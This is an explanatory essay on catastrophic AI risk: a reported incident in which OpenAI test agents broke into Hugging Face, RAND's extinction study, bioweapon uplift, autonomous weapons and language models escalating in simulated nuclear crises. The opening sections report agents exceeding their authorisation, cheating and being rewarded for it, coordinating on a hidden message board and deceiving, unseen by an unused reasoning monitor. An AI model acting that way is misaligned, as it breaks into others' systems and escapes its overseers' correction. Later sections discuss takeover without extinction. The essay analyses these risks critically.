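The alternative is that OpenAI ran a dangerous test carelessly. It gave agents impossible hacking tasks, large budgets and reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also failed to act on several earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI had software for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not use it on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Hugging Face was also an unusually exposed target. Its business involves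 running models and code from strangers, as Martin Alderson notes in a commentary discussed by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). In TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, Bonta blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety.

These accounts are more compatible than they seem. A model like GPT-4, which could handle only tasks of a few minutes, could have run in the same badly secured environment for a week without organising anything. The carelessness mattered because the agents were capable and persistent enough to exploit it. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded it. Better security would contain the tendency to cheat but would not remove it.

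OpenAI's later experiments are the strongest evidence for those who blame the test. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. How much this helps depends on how many agents are running. If 1 in 100 misbehaves, 50,000 agents include 500 that misbehave, and a hundredfold reduction still leaves five. In July, a single request for help started the message board that 1,200 agents later used.

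The break-in was not a full case of "loss of control" in the strict sense, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop a system, because Hugging Face shut the agents out and OpenAI ended the tests once it found out. The *International AI Safety Report*'s February judgement that current systems could not cause loss of control still holds in that sense. But for eleven days OpenAI did not know what the agents were doing, so its ability to switch them off was of little use.

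### Whether people read too much into it

Some people dismissed the break-in as a marketing stunt, which Platformer calls ridiculous. Hugging Face announced the attack before anyone knew where it came from, and OpenAI has been sued over it.

Sceptical researchers have a better objection. A year before the break-in, the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, was repeating the mistakes of the 1970s studies that tried to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in their animals.

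The Hugging Face transcripts are also easy to misread. An agent that finds the message board writes, "OH MY GOD!", and others discuss sacrifice and loyalty to the collective. Models learn from human writing, so such phrases may reveal little about what drives their behaviour. The investigators could not read all the transcripts, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search them and pick out examples. They warn that it may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. They also warn that it tended to adopt the agents' point of view and play down their deception.

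This objection weakens claims about the agents' motives much more than claims about their actions. Hugging Face reconstructed thousands of those actions in its own investigation, and they were a break-in whatever the agents wrote while carrying them out. The servers belonged to a real company, so the behaviour was not confined to a test. A sceptic can still reasonably say that agents told to hack software are a poor guide to agents told to book flights. However, the unauthorised messages began in ordinary training, and OpenAI found an agent cheating in a similar way when its task was to rebuild a software package.

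### What the break-in can show about extinction

The debate between Eisikovits and Hughes left open whether anyone would notice in time if an AI system began a long series of harmful steps. In this incident, Hugging Face did notice in time, within days, but OpenAI did not, even though it had the agents' written reasoning on its own computers.

The incident does not show how likely extinction is. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said in November that he considered the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI "close to zero", although his company had been the victim. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), which reports the remark, notes that this is a personal judgement and that the rate of future catastrophes can't be derived from measuring failures of this kind. Cotra examined the same attack and was alarmed, and METR's findings added to calls for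 a slowdown in AI development.

Both of them could be reasoning sensibly, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a woman put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% before July. If she thinks such an incident was twice as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it is not, she should raise her estimate to about 9.5%. If she thinks any company testing capable agents carelessly would have had such an incident sooner or later, whatever the long-term danger, she should leave it at 5%. She cannot determine from the transcripts which assumption is right.

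OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded testing how far the agents would go, although The Decoder lists this among the questions that METR thinks such investigations should answer. Nobody has therefore published whether the agents that broke into Hugging Face for a test score would have refused to shut down a hospital if that had been the way to get the clues from its computers.

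## RAND's 2025 study of how AI could kill everyone

In May 2025, three researchers at RAND, an American think tank famous for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether an AI could kill everyone on Earth. That would be far harder than killing some patients by shutting down a hospital, because people live in Arctic villages, on remote islands and aboard submarines, and one surviving community might eventually repopulate the planet.

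Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon titled their study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He writes that pandemics and nuclear war seem more real to him than doom from AI, and that the team had to set aside its scepticism before it began.

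### The hypothesis

The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively" an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this by looking for such a scenario. They worked out on paper what each route to extinction would take, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the study a wargame.

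The RAND team asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. Yudkowsky and Soares's book is largely about why an AI would seek control, so the two works overlap less than their titles suggest. The team counted only the death of every human being, which excluded even a permanent collapse of civilisation, an outcome Ord would call an existential catastrophe.

The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute. It would have survived even if the team had found a plan with a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, which no one would call safe. How reassuring the result is also depends on how widely the team searched. They examined three routes: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet.

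### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that some people would survive even if an AI launched them all. To kill all 8.2 billion people in the world, each warhead would have to kill more than 680,000 on average. The Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs killed about 100,000 each. Many modern warheads are much more powerful, but outside the big cities people live too far apart for one warhead to kill 680,000.

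Most of the deaths would therefore have to come from the after-effects. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail around the world. Scientific American gives two of the team's reasons for thinking that these effects would not kill everyone. Even if the warheads exploded over the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

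The dinosaur comparison shows that nuclear war would be a smaller disaster than one that caused a mass extinction, but not that people would survive it. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia and colleagues is better evidence that some would. They estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people within two years, mostly through famine. That would leave about three billion alive, although the war they modelled used well under half of today's warheads.

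*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which generally presents AI as a greater danger than RAND does, also describes a catastrophic nuclear winter as unlikely with today's arsenals, but much more likely if arsenals were orders of magnitude larger. Growth on that scale has happened before: the destructive power of the world's explosives increased ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s. RAND's conclusion applies to the weapons that exist now, so it could become outdated if AI made weapons much cheaper to build.

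A commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* was more pessimistic in October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100*, it sorted hundreds of threats into four categories and put two in the highest, for those that could cause extinction by 2100: nuclear conflict and the famine that would follow, and the malicious use of AI, including to develop biological weapons. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) adds that both remain unlikely.

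Much of this disagreement comes from different standards of proof. The Lancet commission asked whether a threat has the potential to cause extinction, while RAND wanted a conclusive case. Someone who thinks a full nuclear war has a 1% chance of killing everyone could accept both conclusions.

RAND also considered how an AI might cause a nuclear war, for example by deceiving the leaders who can order one. The team thought some of these dangers were serious. It ruled them out as causes of extinction because it judged that nuclear weapons could not kill everyone, not because it trusted the safeguards.

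### Pathogens

A pathogen is anything that causes disease, such as a virus or a bacterium. Scientific American gives the example of one that kills 99.99% of people. In a population of 8.2 billion, the survivors would number

8,200,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 820,000

The team thought a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so 820,000 survivors seems like more than enough. Even a pathogen that spared one person in a million would leave 8,200.

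But the survivors would be scattered. With one survivor in 10,000, a city of a million people would have about 100 left, and Iceland about 40. Most villages would have none. Humanity's recovery would depend on enough survivors finding one another and being able to feed themselves. The RAND team recognised part of this problem, and warned in a passage quoted by The Sociable that a small remaining population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

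The calculation also assumes that everybody catches the disease. If 1% of people avoid infection, 82 million survive even if the disease kills everyone it infects. Isolation has worked before. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa closed its harbours and recorded no deaths from the disease, while neighbouring Western Samoa let a ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people.

The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost 100% lethal and that an AI could help spread it worldwide quickly. They saw isolated communities as the main obstacle, because some groups would cut themselves off and the AI would have to find and kill them by other means. The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility".

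### How much AI helps with biological weapons

Many AI executives also say they fear biological weapons most. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that almost all the AI leaders its journalists ask about this in private cite a deadly pathogen that spreads too quickly to stop. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and the heads of AI at Microsoft and Meta have signed an open letter about the risk. They worry mainly about people using AI to do harm, a risk that wouldn't depend on whether an AI could want to kill anyone.

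The best experiment on the subject so far is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience practical tasks relevant to work with viruses. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

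Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completing the whole series. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though each difference could have been due to chance. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. They tested models from mid-2025, and the models of 2026 are considerably stronger.

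Anthropic judges its own models against a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In May 2025, the company could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached an earlier version of the lower threshold, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

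These findings are compatible because they concern different people. A novice mainly lacks hands-on lab practice, which a chatbot can't supply, while a well-resourced group already has trained staff and may save months with a chatbot's advice. The higher threshold is the relevant one here, because RAND's extinction scenario would require weapons much worse than any that exist. Even a model that crossed that threshold might not be able to help cause anything deadlier than a severe pandemic. Anthropic is also assessing its own product, and outsiders can't repeat most of its tests.

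Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that good advice would be enough. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares the work to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece brings down the whole model. If designing biological agents on a computer were that reliable, he says, drug design would be easy. He adds that chemical weapons remain rare, even though information about them has long been public, because laws and controls on supplies work. His examples are good evidence that the task is hard, but weaker evidence that a patient group would fail if it could keep trying after many failures.

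Expert forecasts are higher than these results might suggest, but they include events far short of human extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey described by Axios, 272 researchers put the chance that AI's dangerous capabilities lead to a catastrophe by 2030 at 12%, or above 20% without efforts to reduce the risk. Those capabilities include weapons development, hacking, mass manipulation and systems that copy themselves. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, about one person in 8,200, or more than $100 billion in damage, so an expensive cyberattack that killed nobody could count.

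### Greenhouse gases

Ordinary climate change did not meet RAND's standard, even if an AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer and his colleagues calculated that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce every year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

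This is the only one of the three routes the team judged sufficient to kill everyone without extra measures against survivors. In the full report, they call it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They stop short of calling the hypothesis refuted because "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect" (quoted in The Sociable), which people could bring about without AI.

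That is a strange reason not to reject the hypothesis, because an AI might be able to kill everyone even if people could too. It would be a good reason to think that AI adds little to the danger, but the team's own analysis gives grounds for doubting that. An attacker would have to run an enormous manufacturing effort while hiding its purpose, and a very capable AI might be better at both than any group of people.

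Hiding the emissions would still be extremely difficult. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that monitoring stations had detected about 13,000 tonnes a year of unexpected emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. RAND's scenario involves more than 10,000 times that amount. The planet would also take years to heat up, which would give people time to find the factories, although they could not easily remove gas already in the air.

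### The four capabilities in 2026

Whichever route an AI took, the RAND team concluded that it would fail unless it had all of these:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing until it was too late;
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

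There is no public evidence that any AI system of 2026 has the objective of killing everyone. But a person could give an AI that objective, and a few people have wanted mass death. For example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which preached a coming apocalypse, released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

Soares thinks an AI would not need the objective of killing everyone, since he expects people to die as a side effect of its building work. RAND says none of its scenarios could happen by accident. Both claims can be true, because RAND studied only deliberate attacks. An AI able to do that much building would be far beyond anything that exists, but if such a system is possible, RAND's list of scenarios is incomplete.

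AI systems have more control over computers than over machinery. No break-in like the one at Hugging Face is known to have happened at a weapons site or a chemical plant. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, had to arrive on a USB drive. That supports her point, but the attacker still got past the barrier with the help of whoever plugged in the drive.

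Of the abilities an AI would need, current systems come closest to having persuasion and concealment, as OpenAI's slowness to notice its own agents' break-in suggests. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, says scientists already ask AI models which experiments to run, so he finds it easy to imagine a much more capable system tricking one of them. But the agents did not fool Hugging Face for even a week, and RAND's routes to extinction would require deceiving many watchful organisations, possibly for years.

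Operating without people is the capability AI systems are furthest from having. They depend on power stations, cooling equipment and replacement chips, all of which people maintain. If a pandemic killed most engineers, the data centres would soon shut down, probably before the AI had killed everyone in the isolated communities. A system could hire people to do much of its physical work beforehand, but it could not rely on them once they were dying.

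Soares thinks robots could eventually fill the gap. If they could build power plants, factories and more robots, he argues, people might pass the point of no return without noticing. Scripps News responds that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and that the robots are far from being able to build one another. That is some reassurance for the next few years. A robot industry able to run itself would also be large and visible, so people would have some chance to act before it was complete.

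The fourth capability also affects when an AI might act. An AI that needed people to keep it running would have a strong reason not to kill them yet, whatever its goals.

Vermeer still thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to, and notes that developers have already seen AI scheme and deceive.

### Taking control without killing everyone

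The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that studies threats to human survival, replied to RAND that a conqueror rarely kills the whole population. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million people, and the Netherlands surrendered. At the same ratio, about a million deaths would be enough to make the whole world surrender.

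The example leaves out most of why the bombing worked. The German army had already been fighting in the Netherlands for four days, more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in the campaign, and the Germans threatened to bomb other cities. Afterwards, they had soldiers and police to enforce their orders. An AI would need its own way to make people obey after the first shock, whether through human allies, robots or control of things people could not do without.

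The Dutch also regained their freedom after five years, because armies from other countries defeated Germany. An AI's control would have to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. This difference supports the Observatory's argument, because if the whole world had surrendered, there would be no outside army to free it.

Its main argument, which does not depend on the ratio, is that the AI would have no need to hurry or hide once people could no longer resist it or switch it off. It could leave isolated communities for decades, and nobody could close the chemical plants. The obstacles RAND found would mostly apply to an AI that attacks while people still run the world, which is the worst time for it to start.

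RAND's defenders can answer that the team deliberately asked a narrower question, whether the available techniques could kill everyone, and that loss of control does not make a nuclear warhead more powerful. This is a fair defence of the nuclear calculation but a weaker one of the four capabilities, because losing control of an AI is one way it could acquire the last three. The narrower question also means that an AI could cause an existential catastrophe without contradicting anything in RAND's study.

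The Observatory also asks why an advanced AI would restrict itself to three methods that people had already thought of. Soares similarly says that the system that worries him "does not need to take our nukes", because it could develop better technology. Xing calls such appeals to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving" and wants a chain of physical evidence before governments make laws. He is right that nobody can test a claim about unknown weapons, but leaving them out of the calculation amounts to making another untestable assumption, that they won't exist.

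RAND studied each route separately, which leaves another gap. The team acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine methods, and humanity may not survive one disaster straight after another, even if it could survive each on its own. Nuclear weapons might therefore still contribute to extinction, even though RAND found that they would leave survivors if used alone.

### From the study to policy

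RAND's figures for warheads, survivors and the mass of gas are the most durable part of the study because critics can check them and they do not depend on any theory of how AI thinks. They rule out the simplistic extinction scenario in which an AI takes control of the missiles and everyone dies. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, similarly concludes that human extinction may seem unlikely but that no one can exclude it.

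A 2026 Los Angeles Times column, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, made the result sound firmer than it is. The columnist wrote that the RAND team said extinction threats could not be ruled out but thought "they probably should be", which reverses the emphasis of the findings on pathogens and greenhouse gases. The column also quotes Vermeer's recent remark that predictions of extinction from AI are "better understood as prophecies" because each rests on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. His own list of four capabilities also rests on such assumptions, including that survivors would need to be hunted down.

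Vermeer opposes stopping AI development as a precaution. He argues that a shutdown makes sense only if people care little about AI's benefits, and that they care a great deal. But people can badly want something and still have good reason to wait for it, as when a patient postpones an operation until the hospital has fixed its anaesthetic machine. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how much the delay would reduce that likelihood, and what people would lose by waiting. RAND's study estimates none of these, so it supports neither a shutdown nor his case against one.

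His advice on what to do is better supported. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics, and research on AI safety. The first three would make it harder for any attacker, human or AI, to cause extinction, and would be worth having even if no AI ever attacked people.

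## Autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command

Armies already use weapons that can select and attack targets without a human decision on each one. Campaigners call them killer robots, but the more careful term is autonomous weapons. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the definition depends on what a weapon does, not on how it looks. The ones in the news are mostly small aircraft.

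### Where the human decides

A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, detects signals from air defence radar and dives at the source. It needs neither a camera nor anything most people would call AI. Its operators choose the area and the time, but not the particular radar, so they may not know exactly what it will strike.

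Newer drones use cameras. In a design common in Ukraine, a pilot steers the drone by video link and chooses a target on the screen. The software then locks on, finding the target in each new frame and steering the drone towards it. If jamming cuts the link, the drone can finish the attack alone. According to the computer scientist Simon Thorne in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much*, Ukraine's defence ministry said in August 2026 that its forces were using more than 70 AI and computer vision systems to strike targets.

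Such a drone is not fully autonomous, since the pilot chose the target. But the software can often recognise vehicles and soldiers too, and a programmer could let it lock on to one without waiting for approval. Good evidence of fully autonomous attacks is scarce because the wreckage would look the same either way. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but did not establish that the drones had killed anyone in that mode. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, names Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as places where weapons with some autonomy have caused concern.

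Other military AI systems only recommend targets. Israel's army used two such systems, Lavender and The Gospel, in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) warns against confusing them with autonomous weapons.

| System | What the machine does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled drone | Carries the camera and explosive | The target and the moment of attack |
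| Drone with lock-on | Follows and hits the chosen object | The target |
| Harpy | Finds a radar and attacks it | The area and the time |
| Lavender | Suggests people to attack | Whether to attack each one |

The human role may have been smaller than the last row suggests. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions. The army replied that such systems are only tools for its analysts. A person who approves every suggestion has little effect on who dies, even though the decision is legally theirs.

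### The treaty talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has no protocol on autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war apply to them. On 4 September 2026, after more than a decade of talks, a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible agreement but left open whether it would be legally binding.

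Campaigners wanted the treaty's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, to start negotiations on a binding ban. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and a single objection can block a decision under the convention's consensus rule. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that, as a compromise, the experts have two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result. It wants states to ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict and weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest.

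In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations. They could write their own treaty, as opponents of landmines did in 1997, but the main military powers would probably not sign it.

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes one of the group's directors on the "existential dangers" of autonomous weapons, but the dangers it lists are unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible. These are good reasons for a treaty, but none of them is an existential catastrophe.

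### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American military wanted Anthropic's model Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026, after negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a national security risk to the military's supply chain under two laws.

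The courts have disagreed about this. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into the model, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system would "fail to engage". The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly limits its own product.

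The Pentagon told the court that it feared a military computer that would not start attacking, which is the opposite of the danger in *The Terminator*. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons may be temporary. According to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*, the company argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for them. One company's refusal also does little to keep AI out of the armed forces. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists military agreements that SpaceXAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon made in the same year.

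### Slaughterbots

In November 2017, Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, released the short film *Slaughterbots*. In it, an executive presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers later use swarms of these drones to murder politicians and student activists. The drones remain under human control throughout and kill only their assigned targets.

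Russell argues that autonomous weapons would allow mass killing without an army. Someone who wants to shoot a million people now needs soldiers who must be fed, transported and persuaded to do it. If each weapon finds its own target, the attacker needs only enough weapons and a way to deliver them. Unlike nuclear bombs, such weapons require no rare materials and leave buildings standing. They can also single out people by age, sex or apparent ethnicity.

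Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who writes about military technology, replied that the film had left out defences such as nets, jammers and walls, and that terrorists would struggle to obtain so many drones. The war in Ukraine has since provided evidence for both men's arguments. Factories make millions of cheap drones a year, and both armies have hung nets over roads and jammed radio links. The jamming has given them a reason to build drones that can fly without a radio link.

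### Whether drones could threaten the species

If one drone in four killed someone, killing all 8.2 billion people would take about 33 billion drones. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. At that rate, making 33 billion would take more than 7,000 years, or about seven years if production rose a thousandfold. At $400 each, the drones would cost $13 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's annual economic output.

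Getting the drones to everyone would be even harder, because small battery-powered drones usually stay in the air for less than an hour. Somebody would have to launch them near every village, ship and research station, and survivors would stay indoors. Production would also stop long before the last people died, unless machines could run the factories without workers. Drones might hunt down the survivors of some other disaster, but they could not plausibly cause extinction on their own.

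The same assumptions support Russell's actual claim. A million drones would kill 250,000 people, more than the two atomic bombs of 1945 killed, and would cost about $400 million, the price of four or five modern fighter jets. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could increasingly get hold of such weapons, A News reports.

Autonomous weapons could also contribute to an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense without killing most people. Rulers have always needed soldiers who will obey them. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A ruler with enough reliable machines might not need soldiers' consent. Controlling a country this way would take far fewer drones than killing its population, although making that control permanent and worldwide would be much harder.

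### False warnings and faster decisions

Nuclear weapons can already kill far more people than drones can, though RAND concluded that some people would survive a nuclear war. An AI system could help start such a war just by making a mistake.

In September 2026, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an incident from that spring, during the American war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft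 were in the air before officials checked the report and discovered the mistake.

An anonymous source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's opinion, and China might have only protested if a ship had been boarded. The Pentagon did not reply to CNN's questions. The incident shows how an error can gain authority as it moves through an organisation, because people who would have doubted a chatbot's answer trusted it once it looked like an official report.

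Officials have limited time to check a warning of nuclear attack. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15 minutes. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that the people overseeing an AI system may lack the time or information to challenge its mistakes as Petrov did.

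More accurate software might not remove the danger, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that one day in 100,000 brings a nuclear attack. A warning system detects 99% of attacks, and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. When it sounds an alarm,

P(attack | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.001) ≈ 1%

If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the chance that an alarm was real would rise only to about 9%, so ten in 11 alarms would still be false. Having fewer false alarms would be a real gain, but officers who had rarely seen one might be more likely to believe the next, and a rival with equally fast software might leave them less time to question it.

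### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models behave when they make such decisions themselves. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

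On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose its actual one. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate the confusion of a crisis, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and told only the side that had made the move that this was an accident.

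At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to that level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

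| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with strategic threats | Games reaching all-out war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. It was so restrained without one that it lost every game, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a time limit. A developer who had tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it much safer than it was. However, only certain scenarios had deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' other features.

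The rules explain some of the aggression. On each turn, territory shifted towards whichever side had taken the more extreme action, and a large enough lead won the game, so a side that made a concession usually lost territory. One leader was also described as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk, so a model that took risks in that role was partly following the description. The percentages for each model are rough because there were only 21 games, and newer models have since replaced all three.

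Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. According to Futurism, Lamparth's co-author Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University told Politico that AI seems to understand "escalation, but not de-escalation", and that researchers don't really know why.

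Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, so his results are poor evidence about how likely a launch is but better evidence about the advice a leader might receive. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended partly because President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. An adviser that behaved as these models did would not have recommended that concession.

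### Keeping people in nuclear decisions

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks current models are unreliable enough that they should be kept out of nuclear operations. Mediafax, citing a WIRED interview, reports her warning that using them to operate nuclear systems would be extremely unsafe and could fail catastrophically. She also complains that people often discuss human extinction without measurable evidence, while concrete technical dangers get too little rigorous assessment.

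American regulators use a benchmark of one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of a nuclear reactor's operation. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that governments have not agreed on comparable limits for AI and that weaker ones are taking their place. METR's time horizons use a 50% success rate, which is sensible for measuring progress but far too low for a warning system. An enemy could also tamper with a language model, and counting ordinary errors would not measure that risk.

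Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision itself. Russia has made no comparable public pledge. None of these promises is legally binding, but leaders have strong reasons to keep them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that voters would punish any politician who handed launch decisions to a machine, and that dictators are even less willing to share power. In China, for example, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch.

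This argument is convincing about the launch order, but weaker about the information a leader bases it on. In the incident with the Chinese ship, the analyst asked the question, officials read the answer, and commanders sent the aircraft, so a pledge of human involvement would not have prevented the mistake. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* therefore recommends that governments also examine the ordinary sensors, intelligence systems and computer networks around the nuclear forces. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on using AI in nuclear command.

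According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), RAND judged in a 2025 study that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. RAND said this could change if AI became part of the chain of decisions or gained unauthorised access.

### Who gives the orders

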